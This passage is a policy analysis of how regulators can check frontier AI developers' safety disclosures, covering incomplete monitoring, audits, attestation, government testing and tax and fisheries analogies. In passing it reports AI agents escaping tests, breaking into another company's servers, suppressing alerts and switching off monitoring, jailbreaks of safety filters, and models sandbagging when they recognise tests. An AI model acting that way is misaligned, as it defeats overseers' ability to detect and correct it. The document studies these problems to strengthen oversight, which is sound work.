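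Incomplete monitoring produces the same kind of error. Suppose that a developer's monitors read one in five test runs and recognise nine out of ten escapes in the runs they read. If agents escape in 50 runs, the developer will on average detect:

50 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9

The developer then reports only nine of the 50 escapes, even though it has hidden nothing. A rival that has only 20 escapes but reads every run with the same tool will report 18 and look twice as dangerous, although its models escaped less than half as often. A count of incidents therefore means little unless the developer also says what share of its activity it monitored and how often its monitors miss something.

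Agents may also interfere with the monitors, in which case a log that shows no incidents doesn't prove that none occurred. According to Boone's description of the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable, so a lot may depend on how hard a company must look before it can say it found nothing.

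### Damaging facts that developers volunteered

Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after its investigators made the connection. In August it published a long account that included the warning signs it had failed to understand. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's models had behaved. OpenAI has also described taking a misaligned internal model offline because of the problems it caused. The AI blog thezvi called this account "one hell of a candid report".

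Anthropic began its search on its own initiative and published the first results nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It later reported the fourth incident, withdrew an earlier explanation that was more favourable to the company, and released the full transcript of the case it considered most worrying. It also agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who would be free to share confidential information.

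DuPont kept its umbilical cord blood result from the EPA for nearly 20 years, and Boeing kept the change to MCAS from training officials for about two years. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents much faster, measured from when the responsible staff understood what had happened. This is evidence that AI developers don't routinely conceal bad news, at least when the incident is dramatic and involves an outside victim.

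OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion is weaker evidence about whether developers report problems that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway, whereas a failed internal safety test has no victim who could complain. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the public record of AI incidents depends on what gets disclosed, so it can't show how often such behaviour occurs. A developer that never searches its old transcripts, or searches them and stays silent, adds nothing to that record and can look safer than OpenAI or Anthropic.

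Candid disclosures can also be used against the developer that makes them. The Attorney General's complaint cites two that OpenAI published voluntarily, its October report about disabled monitoring and its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. He has good reason to use them if OpenAI's other promises were misleading. But other developers will notice that OpenAI's own publications became evidence against it, and their lawyers may advise them to publish less.

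## Do the figures from other industries apply to AI developers?

Evidence from other industries is a good reason to expect some misleading disclosures from AI developers, who work under many of the conditions that encourage misreporting elsewhere. But we can't use it to work out how many to expect, because rates in other industries vary widely and none of them measures quite the same thing.

### The argument by analogy

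The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Firms misreport more when the truth is costly to them and checking is weak.
- AI developers face costly truths and weak checking.
- AI developers will therefore misreport about as often as firms in other industries.

Ezell and Bucknall rely on the premises but don't estimate a rate. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They draw lessons from tobacco and oil companies that hid what they knew, but don't suggest that AI companies have the same incentives or motives, and they point out that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They conclude only that someone independent should verify what companies claim. This conclusion is easier to defend than the full analogy because it holds even if most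 developers are honest.

### Competition, strict standards and cheating

The bank study supports the first premise, since banks understated their risks more when they were short of capital. So do car emissions tests in New York State. Private garages carry out these tests, and a garage that passes a dirty car can hope to keep its owner's repair business. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car. Competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, so commercial pressure did more harm where checking was weak. New garages were more lenient than established ones, which suggests that AI companies trying to catch up need watching at least as closely as the market leaders.

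The comparison is imperfect because the garage's customer wants a false result, whereas most customers of an AI developer would want to know if its model is dangerous. In this respect, a garage is more like an outside evaluator that a developer hires. If developers can choose their evaluators, the evaluators may compete for their business by being lenient.

Carmakers are a closer match to AI developers, since they report on their own products. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a study by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who used roadside sensor readings from 288,350 vehicles in Europe. Competition again increased cheating, but strict standards mattered more. Each 1% tightening of the emissions limit raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. They inferred misconduct from a model of emissions, prices and competition,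 so the exact figure is uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, because a stricter limit costs more to meet, which makes cheating more profitable.

AI developers mostly write their own standards, so they have less need to lie about meeting them. A carmaker that can't meet a legal limit has to spend more, withdraw the car or cheat, while an AI developer can often just rewrite its safety framework. But a developer can also interpret its own rules generously, as OpenAI's critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, which makes it hard for outsiders to prove that a statement about compliance is false. The likely result is fewer provable lies and less informative reports. If California replaces these frameworks with strict official standards, Hu and Chopra's result suggests that misreporting could increase unless the state also gets better at checking.

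### Costly truths and weak checks at AI developers

A bad test result can delay a company's model while a competitor releases one. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that this competition encourages companies to neglect thorough safety practices, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that companies may avoid doing or publicising research that could reduce sales or invite regulation. Current and former AI company staff wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

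Developers also depend on investors, and a reputation for recklessness could cost them a lot of money, but it is less clear that this makes them more likely to deceive anyone. *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2010) found that fraud among American companies going public became more common as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less common when they were extremely optimistic. Winton's explanation, in Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*, is that a company has no need to commit fraud if investors will buy its shares anyway. During the internet boom, many companies went public with no revenue. If investors are that enthusiastic about AI, developers have less reason to deceive them now than they would if the enthusiasm cooled somewhat.

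Checking is weaker for some claims than for others. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, so a developer that reports a false score risks being caught. Outsiders can't test a model that only the developer's staff use, or see whether its monitoring software was switched on. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases. A regulator could not easily have found that out from a developer's summary of its safeguards.

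METR, an outside evaluator, has examined the strongest internal models at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and published a joint assessment of the risks. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. But all four companies volunteered, and a developer with something to hide could decline.

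### Reasons to expect fewer misleading reports

Only about a dozen companies publish frontier safety frameworks, whereas American regulators oversee more than 13,000 nursing homes. Journalists, nonprofits and several governments are watching those few companies, and such attention seems to expose more misconduct. Using shareholder lawsuits, Dyck and colleagues estimated that the detection rate was 29% for smaller companies and 47% for large ones. They think the main reason is that lawyers prefer to sue companies with plenty of money, which would also make large AI developers attractive targets. But the banks in the study of trading risk were also few, large and closely supervised, and the evidence suggests they still understated their risks.

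AI developers' employees are also unusually outspoken. Researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in February 2026 and warned of the risks (Barrett (2026), *AI safety shake-up*). In the autumn David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Employees exposed about a sixth of the corporate frauds in Dyck and colleagues' earlier study, so an outspoken workforce should raise the detection rate. But correcting a false report takes more than a general warning. Someone has to know what the company filed, know that it is wrong and be willing to say so.

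Employees who speak up can also risk their money or their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking up. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites later firings at OpenAI as evidence against relying on self-policing. Koch isn't a neutral observer,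 because he helps AI whistleblowers for a living.

The people who signed the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect those who report illegal conduct, and that the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California now prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports one should be better protected. But late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of employees covered by its own whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

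The best reason to expect AI developers to mislead regulators less often than firms in other industries is that OpenAI and Anthropic have volunteered damaging facts about themselves. But those disclosures come from only two companies and mostly concern incidents with victims outside the company.

### Are the incentives to mislead weak?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in reports about the models they use internally. They reason that the safety frameworks required by SB 53 create a written record, which regulators can use against a developer if its claims later turn out to be false or incomplete.

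California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's published policies, and the state would have a weaker case if OpenAI had promised nothing in writing.

But a false report endangers the company only if somebody discovers that it is false. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. Written records did not stop firms in other industries from misleading regulators. Volkswagen and Ranbaxy put their misleading claims in official filings, and nursing homes left more than 40% of serious falls out of their reports although Medicare held the bills that could expose them.

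Internal documents can be much more damaging than official filings because they show what a company knew, but they too can take decades to have an effect. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the dangers of smoking, although their own research confirmed the harm. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, the largest companies settled with American states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The settlement came 44 years after the statements, when few of the executives responsible could still have been in charge. Internal records did not deter the oil industry either. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet playing down climate risks, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could halt world economic growth.

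A duty to disclose can also give a company a reason not to look for problems. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to share stress tests that reveal poor safeguards, and that pressure to publish could discourage them from examining their own practices too closely. The written record probably deters specific, checkable lies, but it is a much weaker deterrent to vague or incomplete reports.

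### Why 10% is a loose proxy

Even if both premises are true, they support only a prediction that AI developers will misreport more than they would if the truth were cheap and checking were strong. Choosing a number means choosing an industry to compare them with, and the estimates range from 6% of Japanese vehicle and parts makers to 43% of serious falls in nursing homes. The estimate that 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in an average year is tempting because it allows for undiscovered cases and counts firms rather than reports. It still fits AI safety disclosures poorly:

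- It covers alleged deception of investors, not proven deception of a safety regulator.
- In an earlier set of these lawsuits, 35% concerned a company's failure to disclose that it had broken some other law, such as Sotheby's price-fixing. A dangerous model needn't involve any such violation.
- Listed companies must have their accounts audited. No law yet in force in the United States requires an audit of a frontier developer's safety claims, so the true rate for AI could be higher.
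- The average hides large swings. Lawsuits caught 4.8% of companies in 2000–2001 and 2.3% in 2004–2005. Dividing by the one-third detection rate gives about 15% and 7%.

The two calculations below use 10% anyway, to show what such a rate would imply. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

### If each of eight developers had a 10% chance

Suppose there are eight frontier developers, and that each has a 10% chance of making a seriously misleading disclosure in a given year. If they behave independently, the chance that all eight stay honest is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, so:

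chance that at least one misleads = 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

The 95% confidence interval for the fraud estimate runs from 7% to 14%. The chance that at least one developer is committing fraud is 44% at the low end and 70% at the high end. A regulator should therefore be prepared for a serious case, even if any particular developer is probably honest.

The calculation assumes that every developer is equally likely to mislead regulators and that each does so independently of the others. The second assumption is doubtful. Developers race to release models at the same time, use similar tests and depend on the same investors, so they are likely to be tempted to mislead in the same years. In the extreme case, where either all eight mislead or none do, the chance that at least one does is only 10%.

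In a less extreme and more realistic example, each developer has a 2% chance of misleading regulators in half of all years and an 18% chance in the other half, when competition is fierce. The average is still 10%. This correlation between developers lowers the chance of at least one case in a year from 57% to 47%, but roughly doubles the chance of three or more, from 4% to 8%.

### What a year with nothing found would tell us

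Now suppose that nobody discovers a misleading disclosure at one of these developers for a whole year. Imagine 1,000 developers like it. At a rate of 10%, 100 of them mislead, and with a detection rate of one third, about 33 of those are caught. That leaves 967 with a clean record, including 67 that misled:

67 ÷ 967 = 6.9%

A clean year therefore lowers the estimate for that developer only from 10% to 6.9%. The table also gives results for eight independent developers.

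| Chance that one developer misleads | At least one of eight misleads | One developer, after nothing is found there | At least one of eight, after nothing is found at any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 44% | 4.8% | 32% |
| 10% | 57% | 6.9% | 44% |
| 14% | 70% | 9.8% | 56% |

This calculation assumes that nobody falsely accuses an honest developer, and that every misleading disclosure that will eventually be caught is caught within the year. The second assumption makes a clean record seem more reassuring than it should, because the one-third figure is the share of frauds that ever come to light, and some cases in other industries took a decade or more to emerge. If only half of the discoveries came in the first year, a clean record would lower the estimate only from 10% to 8.5%.

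Better checking would make a clean record much more informative. If regulators caught nine in ten misleading disclosures within the year, finding nothing would lower the estimate from 10% to 1.1%.

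## How can a regulator check a developer's model evaluations?

A regulator can check a developer's evaluations by requiring the developer to register its tests in advance, having an outsider repeat them, or demanding technical proof of which model the developer tested. Each method catches only some kinds of misreporting, and all three could fail if the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

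### From the model to the report

Suppose a developer tells its regulator that a new model solved 12% of the 50 tasks in a test of hacking ability. Its safety framework calls for extra safeguards at 15%, so it plans to release the model without them. The figure could mislead the regulator in at least five ways:

- The developer tested a different version. Companies keep many versions of a model at once, and a result for a cautious early one is weak evidence about the one on sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that an unchanged model can become riskier if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
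- The tests were unsuitable. They may have been unlike real hacking, or so old that the model had seen the answers in training.
- The testers didn't try very hard. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, testers who allow one attempt will usually see it fail. An attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰).
- The developer kept the most reassuring run. If the model's true success rate is 20%, a single run has a 19% chance of coming in under 15%. Across five runs, the chance that at least one does is 65%.
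- The summary hid the worst result. The model may have solved all six tasks that involved hospital networks and none of the other 44, which still comes to 12%.

Different checks suit different steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Tested version differs from the one in use | Fingerprint of the tested model, compared with the one in use |
| Choosing the tests | Easy, unrealistic or leaked tests | Outsiders choose the tests and keep some secret |
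| Drawing out abilities | Too few attempts, or safeguards left on | Independent testers try again with the safeguards off |
| Keeping results | Unfavourable runs disappear | Registration in advance, and records of every run |
| Summarising | An average conceals a dangerous result | Regulator gets the full results and analyses them itself |

### Registering tests in advance

The best evidence of how much selective reporting can distort a summary comes from antidepressant trials. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register the trials it will rely on and submit the results, good or bad, but medical journals publish only what researchers send in and editors accept. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner's group, compared the FDA's records with the journal publications for 74 trials of 12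 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) seemed positive. The FDA's files showed that only 38 of 74 (51%) were. The published results also overstated how well the drugs worked, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Turner's group couldn't tell whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had turned them down.

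A negative trial can look positive in print if its authors change which outcomes they report. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. For ten of the negative trials, the published article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Readers could discover this only from the FDA's files, which recorded what the researchers had planned to measure.

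Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. In the meantime, journals and American law had introduced requirements to register trials and report their results, which probably helped, but four drugs are too few to be sure. All five negative trials of one of the newer drugs, vilazodone, were still unpublished, so doctors could read only about its two positive trials.

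The FDA had received everything in these cases, so it wasn't misled. An AI regulator that receives only a summary, as California's does, is in much the same position as the doctors.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their evaluations in advance, and a regulator could ask the same of developers. Before testing, the developer would file the model version, the tests, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. Afterwards it would submit every result, so it would have much more difficulty dropping a bad run or redefining success. The threshold would also have to stay fixed, which is another reason for developers to list every change to their safety frameworks.

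Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can hardly hide a trial with hundreds of patients, but a developer may be able to run a test privately in an afternoon and register it only if it likes the result. A regulator could add tests the developer has never seen. It could also ask for records of the developer's computer use and look for unreported runs, although Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically difficult.

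### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A regulator that can't repeat the tests itself can rely on outside auditors, but these auditors, like New York's garages, may be lenient to keep their customers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had hired private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

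Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but taking the measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800, so some auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of them to a new system that made four changes:

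- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

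Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories still under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this would happen. Those auditors had reported only 7% of factories over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, 73%, were in the narrow range just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

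Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors signing up.

The factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate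 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because there were too few factories to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat readings do little good if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

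Random assignment and central payment could work much the same way for AI if there are enough qualified auditors. Paying for accuracy would be harder, because two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but a skilled AI tester may draw out abilities that an equally honest colleague misses. A regulator could make the scores comparable by fixing the method in advance, but the developer could then train its model to do well under that method. It would be safer to have some testers repeat the developer's tests under a fixed method and let others look for what those tests missed.

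### How much an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. They define four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor can use | What could still escape notice |
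|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some filters switched off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews, and models with all safeguards removed | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
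| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams | Completely new ways of cheating |

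At level 2, auditors can detect cherry-picked results because they rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they are given is the one in use. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, level 1 was already feasible, and Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced.

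Audits at these two levels largely assume that the developer is not trying to deceive the auditor. They are good at finding sloppy work, which seems to cause much of the misreporting in other industries. But they might well miss a scheme like Chubu Electric's, in which staff made a hand-picked sample look random. An auditor can still learn from a refusal, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer withholds access without a good reason.

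A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money, and many of those who are qualified own shares in the companies they would audit. At $1 million each, yearly level 2 audits of a dozen developers would cost $12 million, compared with the nearly $2 billion that the FAA said it would need to stop relying on manufacturers' tests.

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators and negotiate the terms privately. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the result, bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. They acknowledge that these rules aren't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the developer. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. There are so few frontier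 developers that a specialist AI auditor would struggle to keep each client below that share.

They require auditors to be paid by an outside source only from level 3 upwards, and call for urgent research on alternatives at lower levels. The Gujarat results are a good reason to move faster. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, even for a short level 1 audit. This would be easier to arrange before auditors come to depend on particular clients, and Illinois will start requiring independent audits in 2028.

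### Proving which model was tested

Attestation is technical proof that a developer ran a stated test on a stated model and got the stated result. It could let a regulator confirm a result without ever holding a copy of the model, which developers guard closely. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version that uses a sealed computing environment, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't look inside. It works as follows:

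1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The sealed environment starts up, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly what software is running there. It signs with a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer checks the statement and sends in its model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the model and of the test. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the model.
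5. The environment runs the test. The hardware then signs a record that ties the fingerprints to the score, and the record goes into a public log.
6. Later, anyone using the model through a similar sealed environment can confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a small version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, with 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and took about 100 times as long. Most of the extra cost arose because their sealed environment couldn't use AI chips. They expect a version that can use them to cost about five times as much as normal. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full model. A regulator would therefore need to know whether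 the fingerprint belongs to the full model or to a weaker copy.

The method also requires everyone to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried sealed environments on AI chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Cryptography can replace trust in the hardware with trust in mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. In South, Camuto and colleagues' *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the developer publishes four things for each test question:

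(x, f(x), π, H(W))

Here x is the question, f(x) is the model's answer, H(W) is the fingerprint of the model's weights W, and π is the proof that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score.

The same technique can reveal whether the developer later switched models. A regulator picks an answer that the public product has given and challenges the developer to prove that the tested model produced it. If the developer uses a different model for a share *q* of requests, and the regulator challenges *n* answers at random, then:

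chance of catching the switch = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the developer switches models for 5% of requests, 60 challenges give the regulator a 95% chance of catching it.

South and colleagues demonstrated this only on small models, because the proofs take so much computing. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. Newer methods are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about how a model was trained, reports 131 seconds of proving for a 512-token passage on a model of that size, though that time covers only some of the model's operations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a full proof with a check on one path through the network. Committing to the calculation takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas an older method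 took 388 seconds to prove a whole calculation on a 7-billion-parameter model. Spot checks like this may be the most practical option for the largest models.

Even perfect attestation would leave most of the steps in the example unchecked. It would prove that the tested model scored 12%, but the test could still be too easy, or the testers could have allowed only one attempt. The developer could also have rehearsed the test in private, or have a more dangerous model that it never submitted. A regulator should therefore use attestation alongside tests that outsiders have chosen, and should give a score little extra weight for being signed if the developer picked the test.

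### Testing by governments

Governments can also test models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department do. The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in 2026. That May it agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These agreements replaced or revised earlier ones.

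Government testers have found problems that developers missed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers got past the filters in several ways, such as writing requests in code, and found "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that work on many requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their filters. A tester who had seen only the finished product, or only the developer's report, would have been less likely to find these weaknesses.

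The American programme is secretive. It can test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Tucker found that many details of the process were confidential (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

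A government has good reason to keep its test questions and answers secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Neither reason applies to the rules of testing, so a government could still publish which dangers it tests for, how much access it gets, how long it has and what happens when a model fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

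Government testers may also lack political independence. Officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and a government that wants its country's developers to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a bad test result. When testing is voluntary, testers also need the developer's permission, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. A legal right of access would remove that reason, and publishing the testers' conclusions would make political interference easier to notice.

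### When the model recognises the test

An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. The model might then behave more cautiously than usual, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer could report the results in good faith and still mislead the regulator.

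Repeating the test wouldn't help if the model recognised it every time. Attestation wouldn't help either, because the tested model and the deployed model would have the same fingerprint. The regulator could instead compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work, which is the closest equivalent of the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. It would need some assurance that the records were complete, as it would with incident logs. Testers can also make tests resemble ordinary use, with realistic files, tools and interruptions.

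Auditors can also look for sandbagging by using access to the model's inner workings, which Brundage and colleagues want them to do from level 2 upwards. Testers who can retrain a copy of the model could also train it further on the task. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it may have had the ability all along, though it may just have learned quickly. None of these methods can yet rule out sandbagging. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't repeatedly solve hard new problems that are beyond its ability.

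## How can incident and risk reports be made hard to falsify?

A regulator can't have someone rerun an incident the way it can with an evaluation. When an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into someone else's server, the developer may hold the only full record of what happened. Filing a false report becomes much riskier if someone else also has a record and the regulator compares it with the report.

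### What a second record changes

American tax returns provide the clearest numbers. Employers and banks tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each person, but hardly anyone tells it what a self-employed plumber earned. The IRS measures misreporting as follows:

share misreported = (income left out − income overstated) ÷ income that should have been reported

The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates that taxpayers misreport 1% of the income that employers report and withhold tax from, which is mostly wages. They misreport 6% of income that others report but don't withhold tax from, and 55% of income that others report little or not at all. The figures come from audits of 2014–2016 returns, adjusted statistically for income the auditors missed. The IRS planned an update for autumn 2025 but has delayed it, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates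 Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

The second record may not explain the whole gap between plumbers and salaried clerks, because a plumber's accounts are more complicated and people who want to hide income may choose work that lets them. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) offers better evidence of the cause, from an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them, and the next year it sent letters threatening an audit to some taxpayers chosen at random. People hid almost none of the income that a third party had reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. The audits and letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, presumably because so little of it was hidden. The experiment did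 not randomise third-party reporting, but it is hard to explain this pattern by saying that wage earners are simply more honest.

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing for the two weeks before their yearly inspection. In 2018 Medicare began basing its staffing ratings on daily payroll records instead. Kaiser Health News compared the two that July for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average fall of 12%. Homes tend to bring in extra staff around an inspection, so some of the old figures were true for those two weeks but misleading about the rest of the year. Nursing homes keep the payroll records too, but these are harder to falsify because they are used to pay staff, and a nurse will complain if her hours are wrong.

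Fishing crews must record the dolphins and seabirds they catch by accident and the fish they throw back. New Zealand's fisheries ministry compared crews' reports from before and after it put cameras on inshore boats. Reported dolphin captures rose nearly sevenfold, albatross captures about 3.5-fold, and the volume of discarded fish by almost half. The dolphin figure is uncertain because captures are rare. The increase in discards is better evidence, since crews throw fish back all the time. The ministry had no comparison group of boats without cameras.

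British Columbia uses video to check fishing crews' logbooks at low cost. Cameras film every trip in its hook-and-line groundfish fishery, but reviewers normally watch only a random 10% of each trip and compare it with the logbook. If the two agree, the logbook becomes the official record. If they don't, reviewers can watch the whole trip at the crew's expense. Because the crew doesn't know in advance which part reviewers will watch, it has to fill in the whole logbook honestly.

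A second record is useless if nobody looks at it, as the nursing homes' missing falls showed.

### Two records the developers did not write

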